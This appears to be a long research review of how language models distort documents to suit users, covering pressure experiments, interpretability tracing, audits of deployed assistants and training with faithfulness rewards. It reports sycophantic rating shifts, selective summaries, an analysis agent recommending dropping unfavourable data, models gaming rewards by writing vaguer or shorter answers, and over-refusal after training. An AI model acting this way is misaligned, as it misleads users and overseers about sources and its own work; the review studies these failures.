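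In one version, the user said several researchers considered the evidence much weaker or stronger than its rating in the assessment, and asked the model to rate it accordingly. The table shows the share of correct ratings under this pressure as the model received more of the assessment.

| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | With research gaps added | With the authors' confidence explained |
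|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

In the last column, the text describes the authors' confidence in standard terms, so a model only had to find the level and repeat it. These four models still got only 47 to 59% of the claims right. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest instruction-tuned model tested from its family, got 66.5% right. The four models would have made some of their errors without any pressure, but Koneru and colleagues report that answers moved towards the user's view even with the full text.

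Gemma and Llama did worse when the assessment described its own research gaps. The researchers suggest that isolated signs of uncertainty let a model reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. A model asked to show that the heart-failure drug *fails* could use the report's stated limitations in the same way, and a more candid report would give it more material to use.

Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for the commercial models, which preferred credible sources to users. Here the user also invoked credible people, the unnamed researchers, against a text the model could read, and the models were much smaller. The request to rate the claim "accordingly" also mixes disagreement with an instruction again.

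### Requests to support a conclusion

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false theorems when a user asks them to. Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models tested, did try. To check whether it had simply misjudged the theorems as true, the researchers asked it to prove the opposite, and it tried to in 97.7% of cases. The side it argued therefore depended on the instruction rather than on its own assessment of the theorem.

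*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped staff analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, or whether they could justify leaving out a particular date. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. This is the same tactic as reporting only the diabetes subgroup in the trial, though the agent was working with data rather than a written source, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened or compare these requests with neutral ones.

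No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask for summaries of the same long document while varying only the conclusion the user hopes for. *FramingQA* comes closest for false premises in legal and medical questions, but its answers are single choices about short cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) asks models for one-sentence summaries and has an AI judge compare them with the document, but its basic prompt gives no hint of what the user wants to read. Adding hints that favour one conclusion in some prompts and the opposite conclusion in others would supply much of the missing evidence.

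### Where a stated opinion enters the model

Experiments on models' internal workings suggest where a user's opinion might override a source. A language model passes a prompt through layers, in which components called attention heads move information between words. It then predicts the next word from the final position. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's wrong opinion reaches that position in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

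They ran the same multiple-choice question with and without the opinion, using only questions where the opinion had changed a correct answer. They then copied the final position's internal state from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer recovered:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Here Δ is how strongly the model favours its original answer over the user's. It is measured after the copying, in the run with the opinion, and in the plain run. A recovery of 0 means the copying changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

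In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery began around layer 12 of 32. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters attached to two options, which changes the correct letter without involving any opinion. Recovery then began only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore affected the model's processing several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

In one model, a few early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the agreement with the user and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters. Asking "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer affected the model through different heads, which suppressed its original choice.

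Disabling the early heads brought back many correct answers, so the information was still in the model, and the user's opinion had redirected the later step that retrieves an answer. If the same order holds when the prompt contains a document, the model would already favour the user's preferred conclusion when it selects what to take from the text. It could then copy the diabetes result accurately and omit the main outcome, which looks more like selective quotation than misreading.

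This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues traced opinions about factual questions, not requests about a supplied text. Their multiple-choice questions also needed only one retrieval. A summary needs a new retrieval for almost every word, and the main outcome has another chance to appear each time.

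## Audits of deployed assistants that answer from documents and web pages

Audits put questions to finished products, such as chatbots that search the web, and compare the answers with the sources they cite. Laboratory tests of leading questions use prompts written to bring out a particular failure. Audits use more ordinary questions, so they give a better idea of how often, in practice, people get answers that misstate a source.

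The direction of a chatbot's errors matters as much as their number. Finding support for whichever side a question takes might be evidence that training rewards telling askers what they hope to hear, but getting a date wrong is not.

### Errors with no clear direction

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of assistants' answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding words that imply a judgement the source doesn't make. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

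Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. That category includes answers with no source as well as claims the cited page doesn't support, so the figure overstates how often the assistants misrepresented a page. The rate ranged from 15% for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini. Accuracy problems affected about 20% of answers from each of the four assistants.

Quotations are easier to judge. Of the 1,053 answers that contained one, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the wording in the BBC article it cited was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The altered version is, if anything, milder, and it's hard to see why a reader would prefer it.

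Many of the other errors look like plain mistakes. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. Some wrong answers contradicted the user. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested the user was thinking of a science-fiction film.

The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that audit to 37% in the second. The first audit used paid versions of most of the products and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance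 frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

Legal research tools made similar errors in an older audit. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested three products that answer from legal databases, asking them 202 questions between March and May 2024. They scored the answers by hand, using their own legal expertise, and another labeller agreed with the scores on 85% of a sample of 48. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated, as were a third of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

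Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. For a case about the online game Second Life, it stated that the court had recognised players' intellectual property, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant. Magesh and colleagues traced 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers at least partly to faulty reasoning about the documents, whereas the most common factor for Lexis was failing to find the right documents (47%). Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

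### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Some errors tend in one direction even when the user gives no hint of wanting that. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They tested the six newest models in March 2025.

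A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of a particular group ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

When asked simply to summarise 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised the conclusions of 48 and narrowed those of three. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because only 20 of the abstracts had a broad conclusion that could be narrowed. The table accounts for this.

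| Model | Narrow conclusions made broad (of 80) | Broad conclusions made narrow (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Llama and ChatGPT-4o clearly leaned towards broader claims. The two rates are close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, so these models may have barely leaned that way.

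Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. On 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries that specialists had written for doctors. Press officers might have done less well than the specialists, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

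A broader claim isn't always more welcome. One of the counted errors turned a finding that coffee "did not" lead to significantly more irregular heartbeats into a general statement that it "does not", which is still a null result. The pattern fits better with the suspicion that training rewards what sounds right than with the suspicion that it rewards what the asker hopes to hear.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones, but they didn't test this. They see some support for it in ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview and which overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This support is weak, because you can't tell much about how much preference training a model had from its release as a preview. Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on human preferences, overgeneralised 10 of 200 abstracts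 and made 13 narrower, so preference training doesn't always produce a bias towards overgeneralising. The models could also have picked up this bias from scientists, who often overgeneralise in their own papers.

### Answers that follow the question's slant

An audit can find errors that favour the asker only if its questions reveal what the asker wants. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 168 such questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", along with 135 questions from experts in various fields. They collected answers from nine search and "deep research" products. Deep research products search repeatedly and write a long report. The results date from August 2025.

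GPT-5 judged the answers. It split each answer into statements, marked whether each statement agreed with the question's slant, and checked the statements against the listed pages. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against that slant.

| Product | One-sided answers to slanted questions | Relevant statements that no listed page supports | Citations that support their statement |
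|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

The figures for support need some caution. GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks). About 15% of the pages wouldn't open, and the researchers left those out, so a statement supported only by one of them would count as unsupported. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. A citation is accurate if the listed page supports the statement, so if 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, most of those must have been attached to statements that the judge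 had classified as filler.

The rates of one-sidedness don't show which side the answers took. An answer would count as one-sided even if it argued only against the question's slant or made only neutral statements. Venkit and colleagues had the labels needed to separate these cases, but they published only the combined rate. Their evidence on direction is a pair of examples in which GPT-5 deep research argued for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it shouldn't. They call this sycophantic.

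A request for reasons to ban something invites one side of the argument, and an answer can give that side without misstating any page. It misrepresents the sources if it implies that they favour a ban when on balance they don't. The audit didn't check for this. GPT-5 deep research had the fewest unsupported statements of the six systems, yet more than half of its answers to slanted questions were one-sided. Similarly, the misleading summary of the heart-failure trial contained supported sentences but left others out.

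The BBC/EBU news audit offers only suggestive evidence that assistants tailor answers to the user. According to its companion toolkit, the audit did not focus on leading questions. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Canada's public broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian public broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. But these were different products, and each prompt had asked for the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, either of which could explain the difference.

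Products seem to do better when the question contains a false statement they can look up. Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions based on a mistaken view of the law, and the tools were more accurate on these than on any other kind. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI answered that negligence isn't enough and cited supporting cases. But the scoring was generous. These were the only questions where a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources, and Ask Practical Law AI refused most of them.

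Sycophancy contributed to 6% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis, 3% of those from Practical Law and none from Westlaw. That is about three answers in total, though only a small part of the test offered much opportunity for sycophancy.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

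Well-known false claims are a fairly easy case because a chatbot can often find a page that refutes them. If a request about a private contract or an obscure trial contains a false premise, probably nobody has published a correction.

### Screening out answers that avoid the request

An assistant can avoid misstating a source by saying very little about it. The sentence "The report describes a trial of a heart-failure drug" is faithful but too vague to be useful. If a test measured only faithfulness, a developer could top the rankings with a model that wrote like this.

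Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, judged answers in two steps. AI judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't fulfil the user's request. They then count a remaining answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it. The test has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Its original judges came from three companies, to limit any bias towards a developer's own models.

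An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6% on the first version of the test, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same requests but uses newer judges, so a difference between an old score and a new one could come from the judges instead of the models.

The screening step could backfire on a leading request. If a user asks how the heart-failure trial shows that the drug works, the bent summary does what the user wanted, and the trial report supports nearly every sentence in it. The faithful summary says that the trial doesn't show this, so a strict judge might decide that it hasn't fulfilled the request. FACTS mostly avoids this problem because its writers chose requests that the document could answer. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence of how a model behaves when the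 document can't support what the user asks for.

### From the size of the problem to its cause

Auditors see a product's answers but can't change how the developer built it. When an answer misstates a page, the cause could be the search software, hidden instructions from the developer, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training. An auditor who wanted to attribute the error to preference training would have to put the same questions to a version of the product without it, and companies don't offer one. In some cases auditors don't know which model they are testing. The free versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the news audit gave users no choice of model, and the EBU's report lists them only as "default".

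Developers can make the comparison. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this reward had combined with the update's other changes to weaken its main reward signal, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

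OpenAI's standard tests before release gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, largely because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in such trials, so the kind of feedback that had helped make the model agreeable also helped get it approved. The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

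OpenAI's accounts don't compare users with paid raters, but there are good reasons to expect the two groups to rate differently. A user who presses thumbs-up has a stake in the answer, and usually sees only that answer and gets no instructions to check facts. Only some users press the button, and they may not be typical.

A user's rating can also enter the data before the user discovers a problem with the answer. For example, someone who uploads a trial report can approve of the summary within seconds, but might not learn until a meeting the following week that it left out the main outcome. The volunteers in Search Arena, who also judged answers to their own questions, showed no sign of penalising irrelevant citations.

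OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test in which it removed only the thumbs-up reward. The behaviour it reported included flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger, but neither account covers whether the updated model misstated documents more often than the previous version.

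## Intervention experiments: rewarding faithfulness directly

Researchers who control a model's training can change its reward and see whether its answers become more faithful. If the starting model, documents and training method stay the same, any change in faithfulness must come from the reward.

A successful experiment of this kind shows that rewarding faithfulness can improve it, but not that preference training caused the problem. The reward could just as well correct a habit the model learned in pretraining or SFT.

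### Rewarding summaries that the source supports

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) describes an early experiment that corrected unfaithfulness that came largely from SFT. The experiment used about 200,000 BBC news articles and treated each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. The SFT model had received no training on preferences about summaries, yet human raters found only 27% of its summaries fully supported.

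The researchers then trained this model by reinforcement learning to maximise

(1 − α) · log P(article entails summary) − α · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

The first term comes from a classifier that estimates whether the article supports the summary. The second is the usual drift penalty, and a larger α makes it stronger.

| | SFT only | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27% | 39% | 57% |
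| Supported, according to the classifier | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Contains the important information, according to raters | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Using the classifier as a reward worked better than using it to clean the SFT data. When the researchers used it to remove unsupported summaries from that data, raters found 31% of the resulting model's summaries fully supported.

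The classifier was much more lenient than the raters, and training can't remove errors that the reward misses. Many of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling a man the Irish ambassador when the article didn't give his job. The model also avoided errors partly by including less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries that changed from unsupported to supported, or occasionally the reverse, during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had made a detail vaguer. The smallest model exploited the reward by writing summaries about half as long as the originals.

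They also compared their method with an existing RLHF-trained summariser on Reddit posts. The classifier judged 94.6% of the RLHF summaries supported, compared with 94.1% for an SFT model and 99.4% for the model trained on the classifier's reward. The RLHF summaries were a third longer than the SFT model's, so they had more chances to include an error. This is some evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes summaries less faithful, though the models differed in other ways and the classifier could have been too lenient to detect a difference.

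### The same model with different rewards

Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, came closer to testing an ordinary preference reward against one that uses documents. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with three reward models, all built from the same small language model. One learned from public preference data about helpfulness, without documents. Another measured only whether one text supported another. The third, their grounded preference model, learned to prefer answers that both followed a document and addressed the question.

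In one example, a user asked for the water temperature at the mouth of the River Welland, which the document didn't give. The model trained for helpfulness answered "15 degrees Celsius", while the one trained with the grounded reward said the document didn't contain it. When another user asked how the sperm whale got its name, the model trained only for faithfulness copied out facts about the whale's size.

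These examples show how each reward could go wrong, but the researchers didn't publish rates of unfaithful answers for the three versions. GPT-4 judged correctness and helpfulness together on 300 questions, and chose the grounded version over each alternative by 7 to 9 points, a margin small enough that it could be due to chance.

The grounded reward model improved answers most when its training data included pairs that ranked a stronger model's answer above a weaker model's. But this version was worse at detecting unfaithful text than one trained without those pairs, so some of the improvement was probably in general quality rather than faithfulness. Similar pairs increased sycophancy in OLMo 3, which is a reason to be cautious about this method.

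Faithfulness is also hard to separate from general quality in *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, compare 35,000 pairs of document-based answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, and trained a reward model on the results. The reward model matched o3-mini's choice on 84% of test pairs, compared with 76% for the best existing reward model they tested. They then fine-tuned Mistral on the best of 16 answers to each prompt. People preferred the fine-tuned model's answers in 66% of 150 comparisons, but this figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was in faithfulness.

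### One training step on the trial report

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, scored each part of an answer separately, which makes a training step easier to follow. Their model received a question with five passages and wrote an answer with citations. It gained or lost 0.2 for each of the following:

- a fact on a list of key facts, depending on whether the answer included it;
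- a sentence, depending on whether the passages it cited supported it;
- a citation, depending on whether that passage helped to support the sentence.

Suppose the passages come from the heart-failure report and the user asks how the trial shows that the drug works. Someone who has read the report lists three key facts: the null main outcome, the diabetes result, and the fact that this result was exploratory. The model writes both the faithful and the bent summary from the original example, with one citation per sentence.

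The faithful summary earns 0.6 for its three supported sentences, 0.6 for its citations and 0.6 for the key facts, or 1.8 in total. A strict checker accepts only the middle sentence of the bent summary, so that summary loses 0.2 on sentences and 0.2 on citations. It loses another 0.2 for including only one of the three key facts, for a total of −0.6.

The training software attaches each sentence or citation reward to the part of the text that earned it. The algorithm then makes words more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. So the model becomes less likely to write "The findings support its use in this group", but it could become more likely to write the accurate sentence about diabetes in the same summary.

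Now suppose the model tries a more careful selective summary:

> The trial included 200 patients with diabetes. Among them, 20% of those on the drug and 34% of those on placebo went into hospital. The difference was statistically significant.

The report supports every sentence, so this summary gets the same score for sentences and citations as the faithful one. Which of the two scores higher overall depends on the list of key facts.

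| Summary | Sentences and citations | Total if the list comes from the report | Total if the list follows the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Original bent summary | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Selective summary | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

For the last column, the person writing the list took the question literally and chose the diabetes result, its statistical significance and the size of the subgroup. Training would then favour the selective summary, even though every check had worked as intended.

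The actual experiment used Llama-2-7B, which had first learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. On explanatory questions from Reddit, further training raised the share of sentences that their citations supported from 50% to 61%, while coverage of key facts barely changed. In a separate test on the same kind of question, Huang and colleagues removed the sentence and citation rewards, keeping only the one for key facts. Support fell from 61% to 41%, and coverage rose slightly. This is good evidence that a reward that ignores sources produces less faithful answers than one that checks them, although the experiment didn't involve human preferences.

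The trained model copied more of its wording from the passages and still cited irrelevant ones, sometimes after answering from memory. The reward for individual citations was meant to discourage irrelevant citations. Without it, adding one to a supported sentence would not have lowered the reward, because the checker read all the cited passages together.

### Training on short answers and testing on long ones

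Writing lists of key facts for long documents takes a lot of work. Si, Zhao and colleagues avoided this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (AAAI 2026) by training on short questions. They used GPT-4o to turn facts from a public database into 10,000 passages and questions, each with a known answer. Some passages contained deliberately false facts, so the model being trained had to follow the text instead of its memory.

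In the CANOE method, the model writes a long answer followed by a short one. It earns a point if the short answer is exactly right, and another if it works out the right short answer from its own long answer without seeing the passage. It earns a third for following the required layout. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

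CANOE also improved longer answers on other tasks. The table shows the share of Llama-3-8B responses in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statements.

| Task | Original model | SFT on the same data | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 64.2% | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Simplified text | 77.1% | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| Long answers to questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 64.9% |

The improvement can't have come from the data alone, since SFT on the same examples made the model slightly worse. The design of the reward mattered too. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model learned to copy fragments, and it summarised an article about the comedy business as "Comedy clubs."

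However, a long answer can earn full reward by conveying the requested fact, even if the rest of the answer is misleading. If the question were what share of diabetes patients on the drug went into hospital, the distorted summary would earn full reward because it contains the figure of 20%.

### Rewarding justified refusals

A faithful model also has to recognise when its documents don't contain an answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, taught this in two stages, using a method called Ground-GRPO. The first stage used 300 questions answerable from the documents. A correct statement earned 0.5, and its citation added 0.5 if right or subtracted 0.5 if wrong. The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents, and added a reward of up to 1 for refusing to answer those.

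A reasoning version of Qwen3-8B attempted 83% of held-out expert questions before training. It attempted 99% after the first stage, which rewarded only answers, and 53% after the second, which rewarded justified refusals. General-purpose reward models that score justified refusals below invented answers could plausibly have an effect similar to the first stage's.

The same rewards didn't work for every model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning training went from answering almost nothing to answering everything, even in a set where only 30% of the questions could be answered from the documents.

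Training can also produce too many refusals. In one comparison, Sim and colleagues trained Llama with SFT and then DPO on pairs that favoured well-supported answers and justified refusals. The model attempted 4.6% of a set of explanatory questions, although 20.7% were answerable from the documents, so it refused at least three-quarters of the answerable ones. Adding Ground-GRPO raised the share attempted to 17.7%. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) penalises excess refusal directly by scoring a wrong answer above a refusal when the document contains the answer, but this also rewards some bad guesses.

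Leading questions don't fit clearly into either the answerable or the unanswerable category. The faithful summary of the heart-failure trial neither explains how the drug works nor refuses to answer. Ground-GRPO identifies a refusal by its similarity to a stock apology for not finding an answer. If a developer labelled the request unanswerable, the apology would earn the refusal reward and the more useful faithful summary would not.

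### Rewarding each step of a search

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, developed VERITAS because search agents rewarded only for correct answers didn't always use the pages they retrieved. VERITAS also rewards an agent when its reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text. This reward had a weight of 0.05, against 1 for a correct final answer. A smaller model, trained on labels from Claude, judged whether the agent had used the text properly, and agreed with a person on 91 of 100 examples.

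| Reward | Correct final answers | Reasoning faithful to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Correct answer and required layout | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Correct answer and faithful reasoning, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answer, with faithful reasoning added later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Introducing the faithfulness reward later in training, rather than from the start, led to better answers but less faithfulness. Xu and colleagues think the reward limited the agent's exploration when it applied from the start. They also considered rewarding search queries that followed from the agent's reasoning, but gave this reward no weight because existing agents already did this well.

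The agent trained with the layout reward reasoned much less faithfully but was slightly more accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement. It often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found.

Other experiments also found that rewarding only the final answer can make reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), answer-only rewards lowered a small model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, while adding a reward for faithful steps improved both faithfulness and task performance. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that answer-only rewards made unfaithful reasoning more common, even when the final answer was correct. These rewards involved no raters, so the problem isn't unique to preference training.

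Agents have an extra way to game a faithfulness reward because they choose their own sources. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) points out that an agent can retrieve very little to avoid having to support its claims, or retrieve so much that support is easy to find. To prevent this, it rewards a correct answer only if the answer also passes the faithfulness check.

### Whether a checker can catch selective quotation

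*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) illustrates why sentence-by-sentence checks tend to miss selective quotation with a German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it left out the 19% who thought they leaned conservative. The figures it gave were accurate, so a reader would need the rest of the poll to notice the omission.

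Checking the whole summary at once doesn't necessarily help. The classifier used by Roit and colleagues did this, but it checked only whether the article supported the summary, so a summary that accurately described just one part of the article could pass. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) recognises this problem and calls it decontextualization when a sentence takes information from the source but changes its meaning by removing context. However, it lists this among the things that make a summary hard to judge, and a reward has to be based on a definite judgement.

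Penalising every omission would be too crude. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model that measures the factual similarity of two texts. It scored an article and its summary at only 0.45 because the summary left out some details, even though experts had rated the two fully consistent. A useful checker would have to penalise a summary of a trial for leaving out the main outcome, but not for leaving out the list of hospitals.

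AI judges might be able to tell these apart, but they don't do so reliably. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let judges use a separate verdict for claims that were misleading because of selective evidence. The instructions explained when to use it and included three examples, but the judges used it too rarely.

Another approach, suggested by the worked example, is to list a document's key facts before anyone sees the user's request. The list would then include the null result for the main outcome however the user phrased the question. This would work only if the person or model writing the list could identify the facts that change a document's conclusion.

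### What one developer reported in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes rewarding faithfulness in an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company gave the model documents and asked for long answers, concentrating on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. One AI judge checked whether the answer addressed every part of the request, and another checked every claim against the documents.

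Because AI judges become less reliable as documents get longer, Reflection AI also generated documents from database records, which let a program check the answers. After reinforcement learning that included both kinds of task, Beam scored 67% on LongBench-v2, a test of how well models understand long texts. The score is weak evidence of how much the faithfulness rewards helped, because the training covered many other skills and a model can understand a document well but still summarise it selectively.

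Beam's training also included a separate reward for helpfulness in conversation, based on an AI judge that the company regularly recalibrated against human ratings. This reward penalised unwarranted refusals and unnecessary questions. The raters' criteria included accuracy and a tone that wasn't sycophantic, but none specifically covered whether an answer matched a supplied document. That check was part of the document tasks, where a judge used a reference answer as a guide when deciding whether an answer had fulfilled the request. For a leading request, the result would depend on whether the reference answer corrected or accepted the user's premise.
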